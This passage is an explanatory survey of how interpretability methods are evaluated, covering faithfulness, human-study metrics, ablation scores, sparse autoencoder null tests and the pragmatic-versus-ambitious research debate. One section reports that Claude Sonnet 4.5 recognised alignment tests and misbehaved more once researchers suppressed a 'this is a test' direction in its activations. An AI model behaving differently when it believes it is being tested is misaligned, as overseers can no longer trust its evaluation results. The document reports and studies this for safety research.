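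Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that it is dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. Engineers can train a second system on explanations written by people and use it to explain the model's outputs. Its explanations will probably sound reasonable, but nothing in this procedure makes them reflect how the model reached those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An applicant who is wrongly told that they were rejected for low income might spend a year trying to earn more and then be rejected again.

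*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that designers shouldn't pursue plausibility without treating it as an ethical issue. If a system is designed to convince people, convincing them serves its purpose even when the model is wrong, but its users want to know when not to believe it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, as the popular method LIME illustrates. To explain one rejected application, LIME makes many copies with different incomes, debts and so on, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The facts with the largest weights become the explanation. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

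Critics call such explanations mere rationalisations, because the weighted sum is not what the model computes and sometimes gives different answers from the model. Fleisher replies that the weighted sum is an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, and can still provide understanding. This is a good reply as long as people know where the idealisation stops being accurate. For example, LIME might be accurate about the effect of an extra £500 of income but not about that of an extra £50,000.

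Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks it is broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. That may suit a user who wants a rough idea of how the model behaves, but it doesn't suit an applicant who is owed the real reason for a decision.

Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the plausibility of explanations written by several language models, and the ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness. The paper acknowledges that the sample was small. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, so the correlation may partly reflect model size, as Kearns suspected of the "general ability" found in benchmark scores. The correlation wouldn't justify using plausibility to decide whether a particular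 explanation is faithful.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test of faithfulness must be one the explanation could fail. Asking people whether an explanation sounds right isn't such a test, because they can't see the computation. Tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them do something, which is a separate question from whether it is faithful.

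### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels. Here is how each might apply to explanations of the pneumonia model:

| Level | Who does what | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | Doctors decide whom to admit, with and without explanations | Speed, low cost and generality |
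| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's output for invented patients | Experts' knowledge and the pressures of the real job |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a formal proxy | A program counts the questions in a decision tree | Direct evidence that anyone understands |

Real tasks give the strongest evidence because they test the system in its intended use. The comparison should include explanations written by people, since a doctor may learn more from two sentences by a colleague than from any explanation generated by software. But experts' time is expensive, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another, let alone to a bank. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language processing, reports that such evaluations are rare in that field.

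Simplified tasks are cheaper and give researchers more control. Researchers can use them to find out, for instance, which kinds of explanation people understand best in ten seconds. But simplifying a task may remove what made the real one hard.

Formal proxies take the least time and money to use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. A team that shortens a decision tree can claim to have made it more interpretable if earlier experiments showed that people understand shorter trees better. Otherwise, the team has shown only that the tree is shorter. The 2021 survey uses "functionally grounded" more narrowly, for how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a paper uses, since a short tree could be a very inaccurate explanation of a neural network.

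Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that researchers would link the levels by building a large table of how well each method performs on each real task. Patterns in the table might reveal which tasks need similar explanations. A nurse preventing an error at the bedside and a moderator judging a social media post both have to make a quick decision about one case, so the same kind of explanation might help both. They admitted that the table would be expensive, because every entry requires an experiment in a real setting.

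### Scoring what people can do

At the middle level, researchers could show people two explanations and ask which is better, which mostly measures plausibility. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

These tasks have no standard scoring method. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and mentions another study that measured how far people's estimates were from a model's output. These methods could rank two models differently, because someone whose estimates are always slightly off might do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

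Barez and colleagues propose three measures for studies with people. The first, explanation utility, is the gain in people's ability to predict what the model will do:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people who have seen explanations predict the bank model's decisions correctly 71 per cent of the time, and people who haven't do so 62 per cent of the time, the explanations' utility is 9 percentage points. With 200 independent predictions in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 18 points, so the explanations may have barely helped. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 5 to 13. These intervals would be too narrow if each person made many predictions, because one person's answers tend to resemble one another.

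An explanation can also raise the score by giving away the answer. Suppose that 24 of every 100 explanations contain a phrase such as "too risky to approve", and that the other 76 teach people nothing. People will get all 24 right and 62 per cent of the rest, or about 47, for a total of 71. The leaked answers alone would then account for the whole gain of 9 points. The leak may be less obvious. If LIME highlights the word "dreadful" in a film review, most people will guess that the model called the review negative, without learning anything about how it treats other reviews.

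Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation can have this problem, because people see the explanation for the same case they have to predict. Researchers can avoid it by showing people explanations of some cases and then testing them on new cases without explanations. Barez and colleagues specify that people should predict held-out inputs, for much the same reason that engineers test a spam filter on emails it hasn't seen.

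People can also score well at predicting a model's answers by answering the questions themselves. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who always knows the right answer and predicts that the model will give it will score 90 per cent. On a test where the model is wrong half the time, the same person would score 50 per cent.

The second measure, debugging utility, applies the same subtraction to repairing errors:

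$$P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If engineers fix 30 of 50 errors with explanations and 20 of 50 without, the utility of the explanations is 20 percentage points. This measure is closer to a real purpose than prediction is, but it applies only to people whose job is to fix models.

The third measure is agreement between people who interpret the same explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

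$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each read 100 explanations and judge whether the model relied on income. Each says yes 70 times, and they agree on 85 cases. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, so kappa is 0.27 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.64. Kappa measures reliability, so it can be high even if both people misread the explanations in the same way.

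### Experiments on prediction and judgement

The best-known experiments in this area used simple models, and all predate today's chatbots. They are still worth knowing because they tested the common assumption that someone who can follow a model will also use it better.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that calculated a weighted sum. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its workings or only its output. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

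People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, as expected, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In one case, the combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms led the model to badly overestimate an apartment's price.

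The researchers suspect information overload. Someone busy checking how the weights add up may not stop to think that three bathrooms is a strange number for a one-bedroom apartment. If so, simulatability was a poor stand-in for good judgement in this task. The result shows that seeing how a model works isn't enough to make people notice its errors. The lesson of the pneumonia model could still hold, because a doctor who inspects a model before anyone uses it has more time and knowledge than a volunteer estimating prices.

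*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. In one online experiment, people used an AI system's explanation to predict what it would conclude about the fat content of a meal. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the system's help. Neither the results of the prediction task nor people's ratings of how much they trusted and liked the system predicted how well they did on the more realistic task. That task was still an online exercise about photographs of food, so it falls somewhere between Doshi-Velez and Kim's first two levels.

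Also in 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed a study to prevent the leaks described above. They tested 32 undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 answers about models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. The students studied examples with or without explanations, then predicted the model's output for new cases that had no explanations. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that nobody could do well just by knowing the right answer. In a second, counterfactual test, the students predicted how the output would change if the input changed.

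Few of the five explanation methods they tried helped. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points when students predicted the income model's output, and a method based on typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. Five methods, two kinds of data and two tests make 20 comparisons, so about one would appear to succeed by chance at the usual significance level even if no method worked. The other methods might have had small benefits that the study was too small to detect. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped them, which agrees with Buçinca and colleagues' findings.

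### When the explanation is a conversation

Current language models often produce a page of reasoning before they answer, and many people read it as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025 Mosh Levy and two colleagues tested whether readers can tell which steps in that reasoning affected a later step. They measured each step's influence by changing the text and seeing what the model did, then asked people to pick the influential step from several options. People were right about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

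Even when participants largely agreed on a question, the most popular answer was right only 42 per cent of the time. So when many people interpret a fluent text in the same way, that isn't enough to show that they understand the model. The study doesn't show that reasoning text is useless, since a reader may want to check an argument without caring how the model arrived at it.

Users can also ask a model to explain itself, and keep asking until they are satisfied. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want models to act more like teachers, by working out what a user already knows and adapting to it. They accept that this is a poor way to examine a model that might be deceiving people. It also complicates the experiments, because the user's questions become part of the explanation, so two loan officers who talk to the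 same model may get quite different accounts of it.

Researchers can measure the average benefit of talking to a model. They could randomly assign loan officers to talk to the model or to study its past decisions for the same length of time, then have both groups predict new decisions without help. This would show whether the conversations helped more than studying past decisions, but not which parts of them helped. It would also show whether the conversations left people feeling well informed but no better at predicting what the model does.

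Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the people in such studies. This would greatly reduce the cost, which Barez and colleagues list among the main obstacles to human studies. But a language model may predict another model's output well because the two learned from similar data, and it won't tire or skip a paragraph as a loan officer might. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation can be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in another subject, or the reverse. A simulated loan officer is therefore useful for discarding bad explanations early, but a bank that wants its own staff to understand the model has to test some of them.

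## Checking explanations against the model's computation

A rejected applicant can't check whether a bank's explanation is faithful, but researchers with access to the network can. They change some of its activations and find out whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Barez and colleagues sort these checks under four headings: causal validity, attribution faithfulness, completeness and stability. (A fifth heading, human interpretability, covers explanation utility and the other measures that need volunteers.)

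### Scoring one component

Suppose researchers think they have found the component of the contract model that handles notice periods. They ask the model for the earliest date on which each contract can end, and it gets 80 per cent of the cases right. Then they ablate the component by setting its activations to their averages over many inputs. Accuracy falls to 20 per cent. (All the results for this model are invented.) Necessity is the share of performance that disappears:

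$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without the component}}{\text{normal performance}} = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

Next they do the reverse, replacing the activations of everything except the component. Accuracy is 60 per cent:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance of the component alone}}{\text{normal performance}} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The researchers then ablate a random component of the same size. Accuracy falls from 80 to 30 per cent, so the random component has a necessity of 1 − 0.30/0.80, or 0.625. This suggests that removing almost any component this large does severe damage. Ablating the researchers' own component lowered accuracy to 20 per cent, but only the last 10 points of that fall can count as evidence that it handles notice periods. The researchers would need to ablate many random components to find out whether a 10-point difference is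 unusual.

The comparison doesn't affect the sufficiency score, which needs its own control. If a random component working alone gets 5 per cent of the dates right, its sufficiency is only about 0.06, and the researchers can still claim that their component can do much of the task by itself.

Necessity scores from different tasks may not be comparable. On yes-or-no questions, a model that had completely lost the ability would still get about half right by guessing. If it originally got 80 per cent right, the necessity score would be only 1 − 0.50/0.80, or 0.375.

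Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If ablating a component lowers the contract model's scores by 60 points on end dates, 50 on arithmetic and 10 on quoting clauses, its specificity is 60/120, or 0.5. The component may well do arithmetic in general rather than anything specific to contracts.

Attribution faithfulness applies to methods that estimate a component's importance without ablating it, which saves time in a large network. For each case, researchers compare the estimate, a, with the real effect, s:

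$$s = \text{performance in a normal run} - \text{performance with the component ablated}$$

Researchers can report the correlation between the estimated and real effects, or the average absolute difference between them. Both are worth reporting. If a method estimates effects of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three cases where the real effects are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is twice the real effect.

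Another check is to copy a component's activations from one input to another. Suppose the contract model gives "not yet" a probability of 0.1 when the clause requires 30 days and 0.9 when it requires 60. The researchers run the 30-day case with the component's activations from the 60-day case, and the probability rises to 0.7. The component has carried over three-quarters of the difference:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.7 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

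This score is unreliable when the two cases barely differ. If their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would give a recovery of 4.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. One measure is coverage, the share of cases in which ablating the component has an effect of at least some threshold, τ:

$$\text{coverage} = P(|s| \ge \tau)$$

Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds may have little theoretical basis. Researchers who choose a low τ will report high coverage.

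Stability is how little the findings change when something irrelevant does. Researchers can repeat the analysis from different random starting points and measure how well the results match. They can also vary the method's settings and divide the range of the results by their average, or reword the inputs and calculate

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } s}{\text{average of } s^2}$$

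If ablation has an effect of 0.6 for two wordings of a clause and 0 for a third, the variance is 0.08, the average square is 0.24 and the consistency is about 0.67. Stability is a form of reliability, so a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide what counts as a component before they can ablate one. Single neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and using only a few features at a time.

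Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find these directions. An autoencoder rebuilds each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the direction for feature j, and z<sub>j</sub> is how active the feature is. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

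The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most of the z<sub>j</sub> to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The same activations can have more than one decomposition. For example, (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) and also 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Each sum is exact and uses two features. Training on many activations favours directions that keep the total penalty low, but these need not be the directions the network uses.

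People usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces (explained variance), how many features are active at once on average (sparsity), and how accurate the features' descriptions are, which a language model can score automatically. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it for a short description of the feature. A separate copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Half of those passages activated it, so guessing would score about 0.5.

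None of these scores shows that the network uses a feature. An autoencoder with high explained variance also reproduces information that no later step uses. Sparsity largely reflects a setting the researchers chose. A good description lets us predict when a feature will be active, but not what the network does as a result. For example, a feature for notice periods could have a perfect description even if the contract model did not use it.

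A stricter test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure its loss, which is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the correct next words:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the activations ablated, the recovery is 0.95. The score is this close to 1 only because ablation raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.4, which means that the correct next word typically gets about two-thirds of its former probability. The score also covers all the features together, so to find out whether the network uses a particular feature, researchers still have to change that feature and watch the output.

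### Looking where there is nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of places it tested, and parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear to respond by chance.

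*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce convincing results even where there is nothing to find. Researchers can expose this problem by deliberately running a method on such a case, which is called a null test. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some kinds of map changed, as they should have, but a popular method called guided backpropagation still produced a neat outline of the object in the photograph. The outline came mainly from the photograph itself, but a viewer might have taken it as evidence that the network had learned to look at the object.

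Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of the trained weights. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained and randomised networks, took 100 features from each autoencoder and automatically scored descriptions of those features.

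The trained and randomised networks got similar scores, especially among the larger models. But scores were close to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual code, so the method didn't give high scores to everything.

The features of the randomised networks suggest why their scores were so high. One feature responded to the word "papers", whether the passage was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. A random network still preserves some information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured the variety of words that features responded to. It tended to increase from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the randomised ones. The autoencoders therefore did find something that training had produced,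 but the usual score did not reflect it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered 3 out of 3,200. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features, and recovery depends heavily on the design.

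They then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, but kept some parts fixed at, or close to, their random starting values. The main results were:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test intervenes in the network. Researchers transfer some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Features can evidently be useful for editing a model even if they are not the units it computes with.

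However, the closest matches come mainly from a "partly random" version whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell to around 0.6 in another. Training the directions does help, but a high score on these tests isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude much the same, and say they are criticising the tests, not sparse autoencoders in general.

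### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should report with its uncertainty and compare with what they would find by chance. To do this, they apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

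If 3 of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty networks can be enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The sentiment results undermine the claim that BERT worked out the sentiment, because the probe might only have picked up the words. They don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, since a word like "dreadful" gives away a reviewer's opinion and a trace of it can survive a pass through random layers.

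In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. They did moderately well using only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them (R<sup>2</sup> was about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Layers with random weights reduced R<sup>2</sup> to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas trained layers raised it slightly. Training had taught the layers something about geography, but much less than comparing the probes with guessing would suggest.

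An estimate also has to be an answer to a definite question. The paper asks researchers to specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation, e, is then the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)$$

D measures error. For a circuit, the questions might be what the network outputs for each input, and the permitted explanations might be all possible sets of components.

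Several explanations may tie for the lowest error. Statisticians call this "non-identifiability", meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. In the paper's small example, a network receives 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Explanations based on A alone, B alone or both together all predict every output correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't break the tie, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

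Ablation gives misleading results here too. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B alone is enough to produce it, so A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The same is true of B. A researcher who tested only necessity would conclude that neither component matters.

A different experiment settles the question. The researcher gives the network an input of 0 but forces A to 1, and the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Only the explanation that mentions both remains. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which components duplicate one another, so they may not know which experiment to try.

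### Three accounts of the same task

Researchers have proposed competing explanations of how small networks learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two of them and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order. The 120 rearrangements, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a group. The numbers 0 to 112 form another group under addition modulo 113, so the task generalises the addition task that researchers had already explained with angles on a circle.

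In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each of two shuffles into a matrix, or grid of numbers, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the one with angles. If this explanation is right, the 120 output scores should follow a few simple patterns, and two patterns explained 84.8 per cent of their variance. When the researchers kept only those patterns, the network's loss on the test data fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

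In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the same kind of network instead sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place, and uses these to narrow down the answer. Both accounts had evidence behind them. Output scores that follow the pattern expected from matrix multiplication don't show that the network multiplies matrices to produce them.

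Later in 2024, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. In the five-card case, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points, as a shuffle rearranges cards.

This structure explains how the network can find the right answer. We can give each of the five points a different number. Any candidate answer differs from the right one by some shuffle of the points, and the network in effect lowers the candidate's score whenever that shuffle moves a point to a place with a higher number. For the right answer, the shuffle moves nothing, so the score isn't lowered. Any other shuffle moves at least one point to a higher number, because the points that move can't all move to lower ones. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

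To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A wrong explanation can't push this minimum above the true accuracy, but it may make the minimum uselessly low, such as 0 per cent. With their explanation, the program proved a minimum of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained, and ran three times as fast as trying every pair of shuffles. They couldn't get a useful minimum from the earlier explanations alone.

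This guarantee is better evidence than a high correlation because it covers every possible input. More than half of the networks didn't get such a strong guarantee, which shows where the account falls short. The matrix and coset accounts were less opposed than they had seemed, because each described part of the structure that Wu and colleagues found. Researchers resolved the disagreement mainly by examining the weights more closely. But nobody could have told from the 2023 evidence that a second account would fit, or that a third would fit better.

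### When a stand-in replaces the network

Wu and colleagues' explanation describes an idealised version of the network, so they also had to bound how far the real network could differ from it. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in the idealised network, and every score in the real network is within 1 point of its idealised value. The lead can then shrink by at most 2 points, so the real network must also give the right answer.

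Explanations of large language models also often depend on a substitute network. Researchers replace some of a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, or replace whole layers with more readable ones, and then trace how features affect one another in the resulting network. Barez and colleagues point out that anyone who explains a model this way must also check how closely the substitute matches it. Nobody can yet give a guarantee like Wu and colleagues' for a large language model, so researchers can only compare the two networks on a sample of inputs.

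A stand-in can match the original network on every input in the sample and still use a different method. Suppose researchers replaced EQUATION, which calculates how far an object falls, with a table of its answers for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. If they then studied the table, they would wrongly conclude that EQUATION works by look-up, and would expect it to fail at 2.5 seconds. Researchers can guard against such mistakes by using the stand-in to predict the effect of an intervention, and then carrying out that intervention on the original network.

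### Scientific standards for interpretability

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, but only if its claims meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or change the data. And it should predict what the model will do in new situations. They rate four types of method:

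| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must base its output on concepts that experts have named. For example, a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first have to report how much the joint has narrowed. A doctor can then correct that report and see whether the grade changes. "Attention" here means maps of which words a network weights most heavily when processing a text.

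Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on their training data. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers had found with chat data no longer worked when the model processed ordinary web text. Features can also fail to activate where they should, a fault called absorption.

The ratings are Lee and colleagues' own judgements rather than experimental results. They would be more useful if they applied to claims instead of methods. An attention map isn't falsifiable by itself, but anyone can test the claim that the model will change its answer when it can no longer attend to the word "not". Probing is the only method rated "yes" for reproducibility, but a probe can reliably find information that the network never uses.

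A translation example shows why prediction matters. A model translates English into Spanish, and one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el" for a doctor. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is choosing gender by profession, or it might represent "male". Both interpretations fit all the data, so repeating the analysis can't distinguish them. But they lead to different predictions about a sentence that clearly refers to a female doctor, so researchers can distinguish them by testing the model on one.

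### Whether several descriptions can be right

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network needn't have a single correct explanation, because the best description depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to forecast a model's outputs may need a different description from someone who wants to change them. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, how well each explanation does is a matter of fact. The paper adds that even a realist, who thinks that each network runs one true algorithm, needs evidence that can distinguish that algorithm from others.

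When two descriptions of a model's computation are compatible, choosing between them is a choice of language. For example, a researcher can describe addition modulo 113 with angles or with rotation matrices, because both descriptions predict the same result for every experiment.

But the reply doesn't justify accepting descriptions that contradict each other. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict the small network's ordinary outputs, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone forces A to 1. Similarly, the translation neuron can't represent only profession and also represent only gender. When two explanations make different predictions, at least one of them is wrong, so they need to be tested rather than treated as different perspectives.

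Researchers can also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The paper's proposal doesn't prevent this, but it requires them to report which questions they chose. If an explanation already answers every question perfectly, dropping some questions can't make it more likely to be the only one that does, because a rival might have got the dropped questions wrong.

Suppose a bank finds a component in its model that carries applicants' postcodes and has a high sufficiency score. That score may be enough if the bank only wants to know one way in which postcodes can affect a decision. If the bank wants to remove their influence, it also has to check whether another component has the same effect, because otherwise it could delete the first one and still reject the same people.

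## Judging interpretability by its practical use

Many interpretability researchers now want to judge their methods by whether they help with a task the researchers can score, rather than by whether people understand the model. For example, a method might help a bank stop its model from using postcodes. The bank can score the result by changing the postcodes on applications and counting how many decisions change.

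### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda helped work out how a small network adds modulo 113. The team he leads at Google DeepMind once hoped to explain much larger networks just as completely, but in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this aim. The team was disappointed with its progress, and complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

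They now begin with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Then they choose a "proxy task", a task they can measure on today's models where progress would convince them they were getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

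The main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0 per cent of the company's alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model worked. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one direction.

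Nanda's team also criticise their own earlier work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't say how much accuracy was enough or what greater accuracy would let anyone do.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He defended the ambitious approach, which aims to fully understand how networks work. Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate research orientations.

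Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

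Gao thinks ambitious researchers can measure progress too, by testing explanations more and more strictly. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, leaving plenty of room to improve. In 2022, the best explanation of one simple language behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models the team trained to be easy to understand, so it isn't yet progress on the models people use.

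A critic commenting on Gao's post argued that full understanding is probably impossible because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. The critic added that even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and asked how ambitious research differs from pragmatic research if it settles for answers that are merely more reliable. Another commenter replied that ambitious research could eventually achieve more, because deeper understanding would let people correct a fault at its source.

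The pragmatic approach also has critics. Nanda's team usually give themselves two weeks to find signs that a new direction is working. A commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted what their theories would be useful for. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford gives smaller examples of understanding that later proved useful. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of visualising a network to design a record-breaking image classifier. The discovery of "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for language models.

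These examples show that understanding can prove useful in ways nobody planned, but not how often it does, since people remember Newton and forget those whose curiosity led nowhere. Nanda's team accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity but think that too many already do, and neither side has the figures to settle whether that is true.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

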